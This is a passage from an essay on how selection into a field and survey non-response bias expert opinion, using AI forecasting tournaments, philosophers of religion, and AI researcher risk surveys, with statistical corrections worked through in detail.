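A correct "yes" slightly lowers the chance that the specialist is informed, because when the true answer is "yes", 80% of informed specialists get it right, but so do 95% of leaning ones. A correct "no" is much stronger evidence that she is informed, because only 5% of leaning specialists would have said it. Even a wrong "no" is better evidence than a correct "yes", because leaning specialists so rarely say "no".

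A longer record doesn't help if all the questions turn out the same way. After five correct forecasts of "yes", the chance that she is informed falls to about 12%. If three answers had been "yes" and two "no", and she had got all five right, the chance would be about 98%. Anyone checking a specialist's record should therefore look for cases in which the field's usual answer was wrong and see whether she got them right.

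A correct "yes" can still be good evidence for the field's view. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening if the view is true and a 35% chance if it is false (these numbers are also invented). If the event happens, the odds that the view is true double for everyone, including people who have never heard of the specialist who predicted it. Whether the specialist is good at telling true claims from false ones is a separate question. An outsider who becomes more confident in the view because of the event, and then more confident again because the people who hold the view were right, is counting the same event twice.

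Once the answers are known, picking out the people who were right makes the problem worse. If 1,000 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. That person will look skilled but will still have only a 50% chance of getting the next question right. This is the optimizer's curse applied to forecasters. The outsider can avoid it by choosing whose forecasts to follow before the answers come in, or by testing the top scorers on new questions.

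### Weighting specialists by their record

A systematic version of this check lets an outsider reduce the effects of selection without estimating the filter. In the method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts first ask each expert to estimate quantities whose true values the analysts know, or soon will, but the expert does not. For each quantity, she gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

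The analysts then score how often the true values fall within each expert's ranges, and how narrow those ranges are. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only five of ten true values does badly on the first score, since someone with accurate ranges would do that poorly about once in 600 tries. An expert who gives very wide ranges does badly on the second. The analysts multiply the two scores to get the weight of an expert's opinion on the question they want answered, but give no weight to experts whose ranges miss too often.

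If a specialist entered her field because she overrates its treatments, their true effects will keep falling below her ranges, and the analysts will give her estimates less weight. They can do this without knowing whether her errors came from temperament, colleagues or an unlucky choice of field. They also don't need to know the reliability ratio, the strength of the filter or how many people stayed out of the field.

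The method needs suitable questions, though, and many of them. A specialist may be accurate about next year's results and badly wrong about whether the whole approach works, especially if her leaning affects only the larger question. Suppose one forecaster is right 70% of the time in the long run and another 60%. After 38 independent questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 10-point difference the analysts are trying to detect. They would need about 180 questions for the real difference to be twice the standard deviation. Questions about a subject such as advanced AI take years to resolve, and many of the outcomes are correlated because they depend on the same underlying progress.

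### A test on forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant domain, and others were *superforecasters*, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. The 2025 report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked their accuracy on the questions that had resolved by the middle of that year.

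Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, and the differences were not statistically significant. The superforecasters and these experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

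So there is no sign that selection had made the experts worse than generalists at short-run forecasting, but they weren't noticeably better either. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions reward people who tend to expect little to happen, just as the earlier example rewarded people who always said "yes".

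On the questions about AI, however, both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematical problem-solving, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
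| Score that AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in AI systems, so they are closer to a single observation that favours the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1.

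It also isn't clear that the experts did better because they judged the evidence better. People who enter AI research partly because they expect a lot from it would have given high probabilities to fast progress anyway. The results are good evidence that AI was improving faster than most participants expected, so superforecasters should raise their estimates of its speed as much as anyone. But the results are weaker evidence that the experts would have noticed if progress had been about to stall.

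The questions on climate technology are a useful comparison because progress was slower than expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. On all six of these questions, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. One would expect this pattern if people tend to enter technical fields whose prospects they overrate and progress in AI happened to exceed even enthusiasts' hopes. Six questions, most of them closely related, are too few to establish that explanation.

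The Institute also tested whether accuracy on the resolved questions was correlated with participants' views of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so giving more weight to the accurate participants would help little in deciding whose view of those risks to believe. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

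## A test case: why most philosophers of religion believe in God

We cannot check philosophers' views on whether God exists against a known answer, and those who specialise in philosophy of religion disagree sharply with the rest of their profession. *What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports a survey from late 2009 of 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, 47% of those invited. Overall, 14.6% accepted or leaned towards theism and 72.8% towards atheism. Among the 47 who specialised in philosophy of religion, 72.3% accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of the others. This was the survey's strongest correlation between a speciality and a view, at 0.35.

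In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) presents these figures alongside three surveys of her own, one of them with Johan De Smedt.

| Survey | Philosophers of religion who answered | Theists among them | Theists among other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourget and Chalmers 2014 | 47 | 72.3% | 11.6% |
| De Cruz and De Smedt 2016 | 271 | 73.1% | 23.9% |
| De Cruz 2017 | 119 | 60.5% | 15% |
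| De Cruz 2018 | 139 | 61.1% | not surveyed |

In *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers describe a second survey, which they ran in 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 completed it. This time 18.9% were theists and 66.9% atheists. These figures don't show a rise in belief, because the new group was much broader, people could more easily endorse several answers at once, and the new percentages leave out anyone who skipped the question. Among philosophers of religion in the 2020 survey, 69.5% were theists, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, a post on the blog Reflections on What Matters that cites the survey's results page.

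### Two explanations of the gap

Bloggers offered two explanations. What's Wrong with the World (2009) suggested that specialists believe because they have studied the arguments for theism in depth and understand them best. Skeptic Ink's *80 of specialists believe in god* (2013) suggested it was more likely that specialists chose the field because they already believed.

A filter could produce the whole gap, but it would have to be strong. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, gives survey answers from a wider group of 1,803 philosophers with doctorates. Of the 295 theists, 70 (24%) specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with 20 (1.6%) of the 1,257 atheists. Theists were therefore about 15 times as likely as atheists to be in the field. If none of these people had ever changed their minds about God, a filter that admitted theists at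 15 times the rate of atheists would fully explain the figures. But the figures would be the same if people had entered the field regardless of belief and the arguments had then persuaded most of them.

The atheism of other philosophers isn't an unbiased baseline either. Reflections on What Matters argues that undergraduates widely see philosophy as hostile to religion, which makes religious students less likely to continue with it. The post gives no measurements, but such selection could have shifted philosophers' average belief a long way, as with the economists mentioned earlier. We therefore can't infer from the gap between the two groups which of them, if either, holds the view that the arguments support.

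### Why people chose the field

For her 2018 survey, De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and used the answers of the 139 who completed all or nearly all of the questions. They described in their own words why they had specialised in the field, what they believed and whether their beliefs had changed. Two Oxford postgraduates, one in philosophy and one in theology, then sorted the answers into categories.

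The most common reason for specialising was religious identity or experience, which 36% mentioned, just ahead of philosophical interest at 33%. The 36% rose to 44% when De Cruz included people who mentioned a religious upbringing. Only ten people (7%), all Christians, said they wanted to defend or spread their faith. A religious background didn't always mean current belief. One professor had lost her childhood faith during a first-year philosophy course and had been trying ever since to understand what had happened to her.

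These answers make it hard to deny that a filter exists, but they don't measure its strength, because De Cruz had no comparison group of philosophers who had considered the field and chosen another. She expects the answers to understate the role of background, because people don't notice everything that influences them and philosophers like to think they follow arguments.

Some respondents had largely settled their conclusions before doing their research. Twenty gave religion priority over philosophy, and one said that if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of the Bible, he would "redo [his] sums". An outsider can learn nothing about the philosophical arguments from his theism, because he would have reported it whatever they showed. Nine respondents gave philosophy priority over religion.

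### Do believers rate the arguments differently?

If prior belief drives specialists' conclusions, it should also affect how they judge particular arguments. De Cruz and De Smedt asked 802 people, most of them philosophy graduate students or people with doctorates in philosophy, to evaluate arguments about God's existence, and compared the answers of theists and atheists. According to De Cruz's summary, atheists rated the arguments against God more highly than theists did. A study by Kevin Tobia, published earlier, found that theists responded more favourably to arguments for God's existence.

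Bias would produce this pattern, but so would open-minded reading. A philosopher who finds the existence of suffering a powerful objection to theism is likely to become an atheist because of it, and will then rate the objection highly in a survey. De Cruz accepts that such correlations don't show whether the belief or the assessment of the argument came first.

An experiment can separate the two if the researcher controls the influence. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman did this in ethics. They gave philosophers two stories about saving five people from a runaway train. In one you push a man to his death, and in the other you flip a switch that diverts the train towards him. Philosophers who read the pushing story first were less likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. These philosophers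 must have known the doctrine well, and the effect persisted when the experimenters encouraged them to reflect. The order of the stories has no bearing on whether the doctrine is true, so training doesn't make philosophers immune to irrelevant influences. But nobody can assign philosophers a religious upbringing at random, and the size of that influence remains unknown.

### Counting converts

Selection can fill a field with believers whether or not the arguments for God are good. Changes in specialists' beliefs after they enter the field are therefore better evidence about the arguments than the number of specialists who believe. If the arguments are good, we would expect unbelievers who study them to become believers more often than believers become unbelievers.

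De Cruz's survey seems at first to point the other way. Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to unbelief, and 13 from atheism or agnosticism to belief. Of the 33 current atheists and agnostics, 12 were former believers, which is 36% (her text gives 33%). Of the 85 current theists, only 11, or 13%, were former atheists or agnostics.

These numbers are easy to misread because the field started with many more believers than unbelievers. If 10% of each group changed sides, more people would leave belief than arrive at it. De Cruz herself attributes the difference between these numbers to the religious backgrounds of the people the field attracts. To find out which group was more likely to change, we have to divide the number of converts from each side by the number who started there. We can estimate these rates roughly from her counts if we assume that everyone who didn't convert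 started on the side they are on now.

| Starting point | Now theist | Now atheist or agnostic | Share who changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer (86 people) | 74 | 12 | 14% |
| Atheist or agnostic (32 people) | 11 | 21 | 34% |

The unbelievers were about two and a half times as likely to change sides. If both groups had the same chance of changing, a gap at least this unusual would arise about 2% of the time. The table leaves out 21 people whose current views fit neither column, and it simplifies some people's histories. One man, for example, had moved between agnosticism and atheism, spent a time as a theist, and then settled on a form of atheism.

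Roughly a fifth of the people in the table changed sides, but the overall balance barely changed. Believers made up 86 of the 118 people at the start (73%) and 85 at the end (72%). So the high level of belief in this sample seems to come almost entirely from who entered the field.

### What the converts can't tell us

Taken at face value, the rates of change favour theism. Someone who looked only at changes in belief, and not at the level of belief, would find that people who study the arguments tend to move towards belief in God.

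But De Cruz's survey reached only people who were in the field at the time. Faith is one reason to study religion, so people who find it have more reason to stay in the field than people who lose it. As an invented example, suppose that 100 believers and 100 unbelievers begin studying the arguments, and that 23 people in each group change sides. Of those who end up as believers, 90% stay in the field, compared with 50% of those who end up as unbelievers. A survey of the people who stayed would find that 14% of the original believers had changed sides, compared with 35% of the original unbelievers. Those are almost exactly the rates in De Cruz's data, even though the arguments in this example moved people equally in both directions.

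A filter of that strength is quite plausible. People who end up as believers need to be only 1.8 times as likely as the rest to stay in the field, while in Kraay's figures theists were 15 times as likely as atheists to be in it. This resembles the dropout effect described earlier, except that here people leave after reaching a conclusion about the whole case.

The timing of lost faith makes the problem worse. According to De Cruz, respondents who lost their faith often did so as undergraduates, when they first met philosophical objections to theism. The survey included the professor who lost her faith in an introductory course because she later specialised in religion. Most students who give up religion in a first-year course presumably go on to do something else, so surveys of specialists leave them out. The atheists who do specialise are also unusual, because they cared enough about religion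 to make a career of it and may have been more open to belief than a typical atheist.

People also change their religion for reasons that have little to do with arguments. Thirty per cent of De Cruz's respondents worked at religious institutions, where losing one's faith could be awkward or worse. By contrast, Kraay reports open or hidden hostility to the study of religion at many secular universities, and says graduate students are routinely told to play down an interest in it or give it up. A conversion against the pressure of one's surroundings is better evidence than one that makes life easier, so it would help to compare conversion rates at religious and secular universities.

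Even a sincere convert with nothing to gain may be wrong. In *Religious Disagreement*, De Cruz argues that converts can't assume their new belief is more likely to be right than their old one, because conversion changes how a person weighs the evidence. She recommends judging a convert's reasons through argument. Two people in her survey described changing their minds in response to arguments, but in opposite directions. One started as an atheist, worked through many arguments on both sides and decided that the case for God was stronger. The other lost his faith after reading David Hume's *Dialogues* in his second year at university.

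A better study would follow everyone who takes a first course in philosophy of religion, including those who never take a second. It would record their beliefs on the first day and again years later, whatever careers they chose.

De Cruz thinks prejudice in the field is a smaller problem than critics suppose, because only 18% of respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. This seems too optimistic, since the changes she counts include the 17% who felt that their views had become better grounded or more sophisticated. A prejudiced believer who spent twenty years collecting arguments for what he already thought would report the same thing. A stricter test is whether respondents changed sides, and only about a quarter had moved between belief and unbelief or from one religion to another.

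### "You only believe that because of your upbringing"

A believer who reads these figures may also wonder whether they give her a reason to doubt her own belief. This worry goes back at least to the eleventh century, when the theologian al-Ghazālī began to question the religion he had inherited after noticing that Christian children always grew up to be Christians, Jewish children to be Jews and Muslim children to be Muslims.

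Philosophers now discuss this as the problem of irrelevant influences. In Katia Vavova's definition, an irrelevant influence is something that affected your belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Roger White examines complaints about such influences in *You Just Believe That Because*. One can set out the argument against a religious belief in steps:

1. You believe in God partly because your parents did.
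2. Your parents' religion has no bearing on whether God exists.
3. If you had grown up with atheist parents and then met the same arguments, you would have become an atheist.
4. The same arguments can't make both conclusions reasonable, so at least one of these upbringings leads people to misjudge them.
5. If you set aside your belief in God and whatever depends on it, you have no reason to think that your own upbringing was the better one.
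6. You should therefore be less confident that God exists.

The fourth step relies on uniqueness, the principle that a body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to a claim. White, who defends uniqueness, compares an accidental influence such as your parents' religion to a pill that randomly raises your confidence in a claim to 70% or lowers it to 10%. If you learned that you had taken such a pill, you could hardly go on trusting the confidence it gave you.

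Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield reject uniqueness. They point out that scientists often weigh the same evidence differently and reach different conclusions without being irrational. De Cruz takes a moderate version of this view. She adds that a belief caused by a pill would be cut off from everything else you think, while religious belief has many influences and connects with the rest of a person's outlook. That difference is real, but it doesn't make religious belief more reliable. De Cruz herself says that someone raised as a young-earth creationist can have a very coherent set of beliefs, when she criticises Schoenfield's suggestion that we may usually keep beliefs acquired early in life.

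A believer might answer the fifth step by saying that she was lucky to have parents who raised her to judge these arguments correctly, the sort of luck Adam Elga discusses in *Lucky to Be Rational*. She may be right, but an atheist with atheist parents can say the same with equal confidence. Her answer helps only if she can support it with something the atheist would also accept.

### Would the argument undermine everything?

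Nearly every belief depends on accidents of birth. Someone who now knows that the Earth goes round the Sun would have believed the opposite if she had grown up in medieval Europe. Philosophers' technical views can also depend on where they studied. G. A. Cohen noticed that most Oxford graduate students of his generation accepted a distinction between statements true by definition and statements true because of how the world is, while most Harvard students tended to reject it. If the argument works against religious belief, it may seem to work against astronomy too. It may also seem to work against the philosophical views that led someone to accept it, such as uniqueness, which she might have rejected if she had gone to a different graduate school.

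The reply is that the fifth step fails for astronomy. A modern student has good reason to think that her schooling was better than a medieval student's, and she can defend this without assuming that the Earth moves. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second and land spacecraft on other planets, which they could hardly do if their account of the solar system were badly wrong. The accident of being born late gave her access to evidence. Being born to religious parents may also have given someone evidence, such as religious experiences that others lack, but this is much harder to establish without assuming that the religion is true.

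Vavova limits the argument in another way. Her principle requires you to lower your confidence only if learning about the influence gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken. Merely lacking proof that your upbringing was reliable isn't enough. If you set aside every belief your upbringing had affected, you would have almost nothing left to judge whether you were mistaken, so the principle doesn't require you to doubt everything at once. It still applies to particular cases, such as De Cruz's example of a voter who comes to believe that immigrants are swamping her country, then learns that a political campaign targeted her with false stories because her social media activity suggested she was anxious and xenophobic.

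De Cruz applies this principle and concludes that selection into the field is not by itself a reason for a Christian philosopher to revise his views. Learning that his upbringing drew him to the subject doesn't show that he reasons badly about it. This is fair, since his arguments are as good or bad as they were before he read her survey. But if he had counted the agreement of most of his colleagues as support for his views, he should now give it very little weight. And if he thinks his upbringing also affects how strong the arguments seem to him, he has to ask how much of his confidence came from his upbringing and how much from the arguments, which is what the reliability ratio measures for a group.

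### The philosophers who never entered

A filter can mislead people in another way, even if they ignore their colleagues' opinions and judge every argument for themselves, because they can judge only the arguments that someone has made. In *Counterfactual Philosophers*, Nathan Ballantyne argues that thinking about the philosophers who could have been working today, but aren't, can give us reason to abandon our philosophical beliefs. Some of them would probably have found objections that we couldn't answer.

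Selection on prior belief makes the philosophers missing from the field lean one way, so the arguments they would have made don't cancel out. Those arguments might have cancelled out if people had stayed out of the field at random. In Kraay's figures, 24% of theists specialised in philosophy of religion. If atheists had done so at the same rate, the field would have had about 300 of them instead of 20, and they would have outnumbered the 70 theists by more than four to one. If the rest of philosophy does put off religious students, the philosophers missing from it lean towards theism.

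How much this matters depends on how many good arguments are left to find. Philosophers have argued about God for over two thousand years, and atheists in other specialities can also write about the subject. Another 280 atheists might mostly repeat familiar objections.

De Cruz thinks the more serious gap is in the range of views that philosophers of religion consider. Her 139 respondents included 80 Christians, four Jews and one Muslim, and philosophers in the field mostly debate whether Christianity, a general belief in one God, or a purely scientific view of the world is correct. She compares this to choosing carefully among three possible answers in a puzzle book, then finding that someone had torn out some pages and that the undamaged book lists thirty.

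To put invented numbers on her example, suppose you were 80% sure of your choice among the three answers. If your reasoning only compared those answers with each other, and the correct one was equally likely to be any of the thirty, there was a 10% chance that it was among the three you saw, so your confidence should fall to 8%. If you had instead found a proof that your answer was correct, the torn pages wouldn't matter. Philosophers of religion rarely have proofs that their opponents accept, so De Cruz thinks they should be less confident in whichever of the usual positions they defend. Recruiting more atheists would do little to fix this, because most of them would be rejecting the same few kinds of theism. A philosopher who worked on Jain ideas about the soul, or on the Mormon doctrine of eternal progression, would be more likely to add a position that the field is missing.

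## What survey statistics can and cannot repair

Specialists who ignore a survey are easier to study than philosophers who never entered the field, whom nobody can identify. The people running the survey have the specialists' addresses and can often find out where they work and how long they have been in the field. Statisticians can use this information in several ways to reduce *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not.

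*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a large survey that illustrates what these methods can and cannot do. In October 2023, the researchers wrote to 18,459 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 (15%) answered. They asked 661 of the respondents how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Of these, 51% gave it at least a 10% chance. The methods would have to estimate what share of all 18,459 would have said the same.

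### Safeguards in the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent non-response bias. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, announced it in advance and sent at least four reminders. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people worried about extinction had no special reason to open it. But it included links to earlier surveys and some of the researchers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

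About 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing. Most of the possible bias therefore comes from the decision to take part.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see how the two groups differed. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

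Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about these subjects before. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when machines would outperform humans at every task, and 10.3% about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. They conclude that people for whom the future of AI is an ideological issue can't have been a large proportion of the respondents.

This limits how much such people could have skewed the result. Even if everyone in the 10.3% gave loss of control at least a 10% chance, removing them all would lower the 51% only to 45%. But the limit depends on who counts as having a strong interest. About 40% of respondents had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts, and in the worst case removing all of them would lower the figure to 18%. People who haven't thought much about AI can also answer a survey because they are worried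 about it.

### Reweighting to known shares

If a survey has too many people of one kind, the simplest repair is to count each of them for less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 42% of respondents belong to a movement concerned about AI. Members put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% on average, and everyone else puts it at 2%, so the average answer is 5.4%. If membership records show that only 10% of the field belongs to the movement, the members should have only 10% of the weight:

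reweighted average = the sum, over all groups, of (group's share of the field × average answer in that group)

The weighted average here is 10% × 10% + 90% × 2%, or 2.8%. The method assumes that within each group, the people who answered have the same average opinion as the people who didn't.

A real survey shows the same problem. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The last column of the table gives the average probability respondents gave that the long-run effect of such AI on humanity would be extremely bad.

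| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities like a human's) were 20% of those invited but 42% of those who answered, and they gave the highest estimates. The reported average for all respondents was 18%. Weighting each group by the number invited lowers the average to about 12%.

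But the people invited weren't representative of the field either. If AI researchers in general resemble the two more technical groups at the bottom of the table, the answer should be between 6% and 8%. Before reweighting, someone has to decide which population the survey should represent. The method also relies heavily on small groups. The 26 Greek researchers who answered have 46% of the weight in the 12% figure.

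### When no recorded trait stands in for opinion

Reweighting fails when people's opinions affect whether they respond and no recorded trait is related to those opinions. In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are worried about AI. If 30% of the worried researchers and 10% of the others answer a survey, there will be 60 worried respondents and 80 unworried ones. About 43% of respondents are then worried, compared with 20% of the field.

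Suppose also that worry is equally common among men and women, senior and junior researchers, and people in industry and universities. The respondents then match the field on all these traits, so comparing them with non-respondents shows no difference, and reweighting on the traits leaves the 43% unchanged. Reweighting on worry itself would work, but it requires knowing how many researchers are worried, which is what the survey was meant to measure.

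Grace and colleagues found some sizeable differences in their comparison, but most of the traits they compared had no statistically significant association with respondents' beliefs about when advanced AI would arrive or what effects it would have. Reweighting on those traits would therefore change little. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations. Even giving these much-cited researchers all the weight would raise the figure by only 1.2 percentage points.

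A reweighted average always lies between the lowest and highest averages of the groups it combines. The lowest share at any level of seniority was 48%, among people with at least 20 years in their field, so reweighting by seniority could not bring the result below about 48%. If worried people were more likely to answer at every level of seniority, the true share could easily be lower.

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had a 21% response rate to the survey they reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and found that the respondents had started their doctorates more recently, an average of 8.6 years before the survey compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. They thought they could rule out a large bias from the traits they had measured, but not bias from unmeasured traits.

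### Heckman's two equations

James Heckman's method tries to estimate how strongly opinion is connected with answering. It uses one equation for whether a person answers and another for what she thinks:

tendency to answer = effect of recorded traits + effect of payment + unrecorded influences

opinion = effect of recorded traits + unrecorded influences

A person answers if her tendency to do so exceeds some threshold, so this tendency works like the entry score described earlier. If the unrecorded influences in the two equations are correlated, perhaps because worried people like filling in surveys about AI, the same formula applies. For people with the same recorded traits:

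respondents' mean = m + k × λ

The respondents' mean equals m + kλ, where m is the mean opinion of everyone invited, λ is the inverse Mills ratio for the share who answered, and k is the correlation ρ times the standard deviation s. The respondents' mean and λ can be calculated from the survey, but m and k cannot. A single response rate gives one equation with two unknowns, so almost any value of m is possible.

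To get a second equation, the researcher needs something that affects whether people answer but not what they think. Offering payment to people chosen at random is close to ideal. The paid and unpaid groups start with the same average opinion, so any difference between their respondents' average opinions must come from who answered, unless the money changes what people say.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the paid group and 10% of the unpaid group answer, so λ is 1.16 for the paid group and 1.76 for the unpaid group. The average log-odds of a catastrophe are −1.8 among paid respondents, a probability of 14%, and −1.5 among unpaid respondents, or 18%. Getting more people to answer lowered the average, which suggests that the people still missing are less worried. Solving the two equations gives k = 0.50 and m = −2.38, a probability of 8.4%. This corrected estimate is lower than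 either group's average because most people in both groups didn't answer.

The method assumes that the unrecorded influences follow bell curves. It also assumes that payment draws in reluctant people of all opinions in the same way, although $50 probably matters more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer. A statistician can run the calculation without anything like random payment, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the exact shape of the bell curve.

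In a pilot before the main survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. They don't explain in their appendix how they picked the two groups, but AI Impacts, the research organisation behind the survey, says on its website that it put the addresses in random order, then assigned the first 1,003 to the paid group and the next 1,003 to the unpaid group. The offer was therefore random, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the pilot could supply what Heckman's method needs.

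The pilot could supply only limited data, though. The organisers sent the pilot invitations on October 11 and later offered payment to everyone, including the unpaid group, so the only useful unpaid answers are those given before that offer. At the response rates in the invented example, a pilot of this size would have produced about 300 paid and 100 unpaid answers. With a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected estimate of 8.4% would run from about 4% to 17%. The interval would be wider for any question that went to only some of the respondents.

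A simpler use of the pilot, which doesn't require bell curves, is to compare the opinions of paid and unpaid respondents directly. If payment greatly raised the response rate but hardly changed the average opinion, a strong link between people's opinions and whether they answer would be less likely.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski takes the opposite approach and asks what we would know if we assumed nothing about the people who didn't answer. The share of everyone contacted who hold a view is lowest if no non-respondent holds it, and highest if they all do:

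lowest possible share = response rate × share among respondents

highest possible share = lowest possible share + share who didn't respond

In the 2023 survey, 15% of the researchers contacted responded, and 51% of those gave loss of control at least a 10% chance. The share among all the researchers contacted could therefore be anywhere from about 8% (15% × 51%), if no nonrespondent held that view, to about 93%, if all of them did. The survey alone can't narrow this range, even assuming that respondents gave their real opinions and that chance errors are small.

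The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't respond. With a response rate of 50%, the range would run from 26% to 76%, and with 90%, from 46% to 56%. A median is harder to bound. If fewer than half of the people contacted answer, the whole group's median could be anything, because the non-respondents could all be on one side of any number.

The ends of the range are very unlikely. For the true share to be 8%, every researcher who held the view would have had to answer an email that mentioned only the future of AI progress, while most of their colleagues ignored it. Assuming a limit on how much opinion affects response narrows the range. As with the filters in the first section, selection multiplies the odds by a ratio, which is the response rate of researchers who hold the view divided by the rate of those who don't. Dividing the respondents' odds by this ratio gives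 the odds among everyone contacted.

| How likely people with the view are to answer, compared with others | Share of everyone contacted who hold it |
|---|---|
| 5 times as likely | 17% |
| 3 times as likely | 26% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Half as likely | 68% |
| A third as likely | 76% |

In the comparison of respondents with non-respondents, the largest gap was between researchers in industry and those at universities, whose response rates differed by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2. If opinion affected response about as much as type of employer did, the true share holding the view would be between 34% and 68%. Nobody has shown that opinion matters that little, but for the true share to be as low as 10%, people with the view would have to be more than nine times as likely to answer as everyone else.

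### How much a small correlation costs

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out an exact formula for the error of a sample that isn't random:

error = r × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × s

The error is the respondents' average opinion minus the average opinion of everyone contacted. Here f is the share who answered, s is the standard deviation of opinion among everyone contacted, and r is the correlation between a person's opinion and whether they answered, counting an answer as 1 and no answer as 0.

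In the invented field where 20% of researchers were worried, f is 0.14, s is 0.4 and r is 0.23. Multiplying r by 2.48 and then by s gives 0.23, the 23-point gap between the survey's 43% and the true 20%. The formula needs no assumption because it is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation. But r depends on what the non-respondents think, so one can't calculate it from the survey and has to try plausible values.

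With a response rate of 15%, the square root is 2.38. For an opinion that about half of people hold, s is 0.5. A correlation of only 0.05 then produces an error of 6 percentage points, so the 51% among respondents would correspond to about 45% among everyone contacted. This would happen if 17% of the people with the view answered and 13% of the people without it did, a difference that hardly anyone running a survey would notice.

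A truly random sample of n people has a typical error of s ÷ √n. Setting this equal to Meng's error gives the number of random answers that would be just as accurate:

equivalent random sample = f ÷ (1 − f) ÷ r²

For the 2023 survey with a correlation of 0.05, this is 0.15 ÷ 0.85 ÷ 0.0025, or about 71. The 2,778 answers would then be worth about as much as 71 answers from a random sample in which everyone replied.

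The total number of answers doesn't appear in this formula, so inviting ten times as many people wouldn't help if the same share of them answered. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares its survey with one by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was 53% larger but had a 4% response rate. With the same correlation of 0.05, the larger survey would be worth about 17 random answers.

The money would be better spent on persuading a smaller group to respond. Paying $50 to each of 2,778 respondents costs about $139,000. If a survey invited 2,800 researchers at random and half of them answered (an invented response rate), paying each respondent $100 would cost about the same. If the correlation stayed at 0.05, their answers would be about as informative as 360 random ones.

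A sample equivalent to 71 random answers is still informative. An error of 6 points in either direction would put the true share between 45% and 57%, so more than a small minority would hold the concern. The result is much less reliable if the correlation is 0.2. People with the view would then be about 2.5 times as likely to answer as the rest, the true share would be 29%, and the survey would be equivalent to about four random answers.

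### Asking the people who didn't answer

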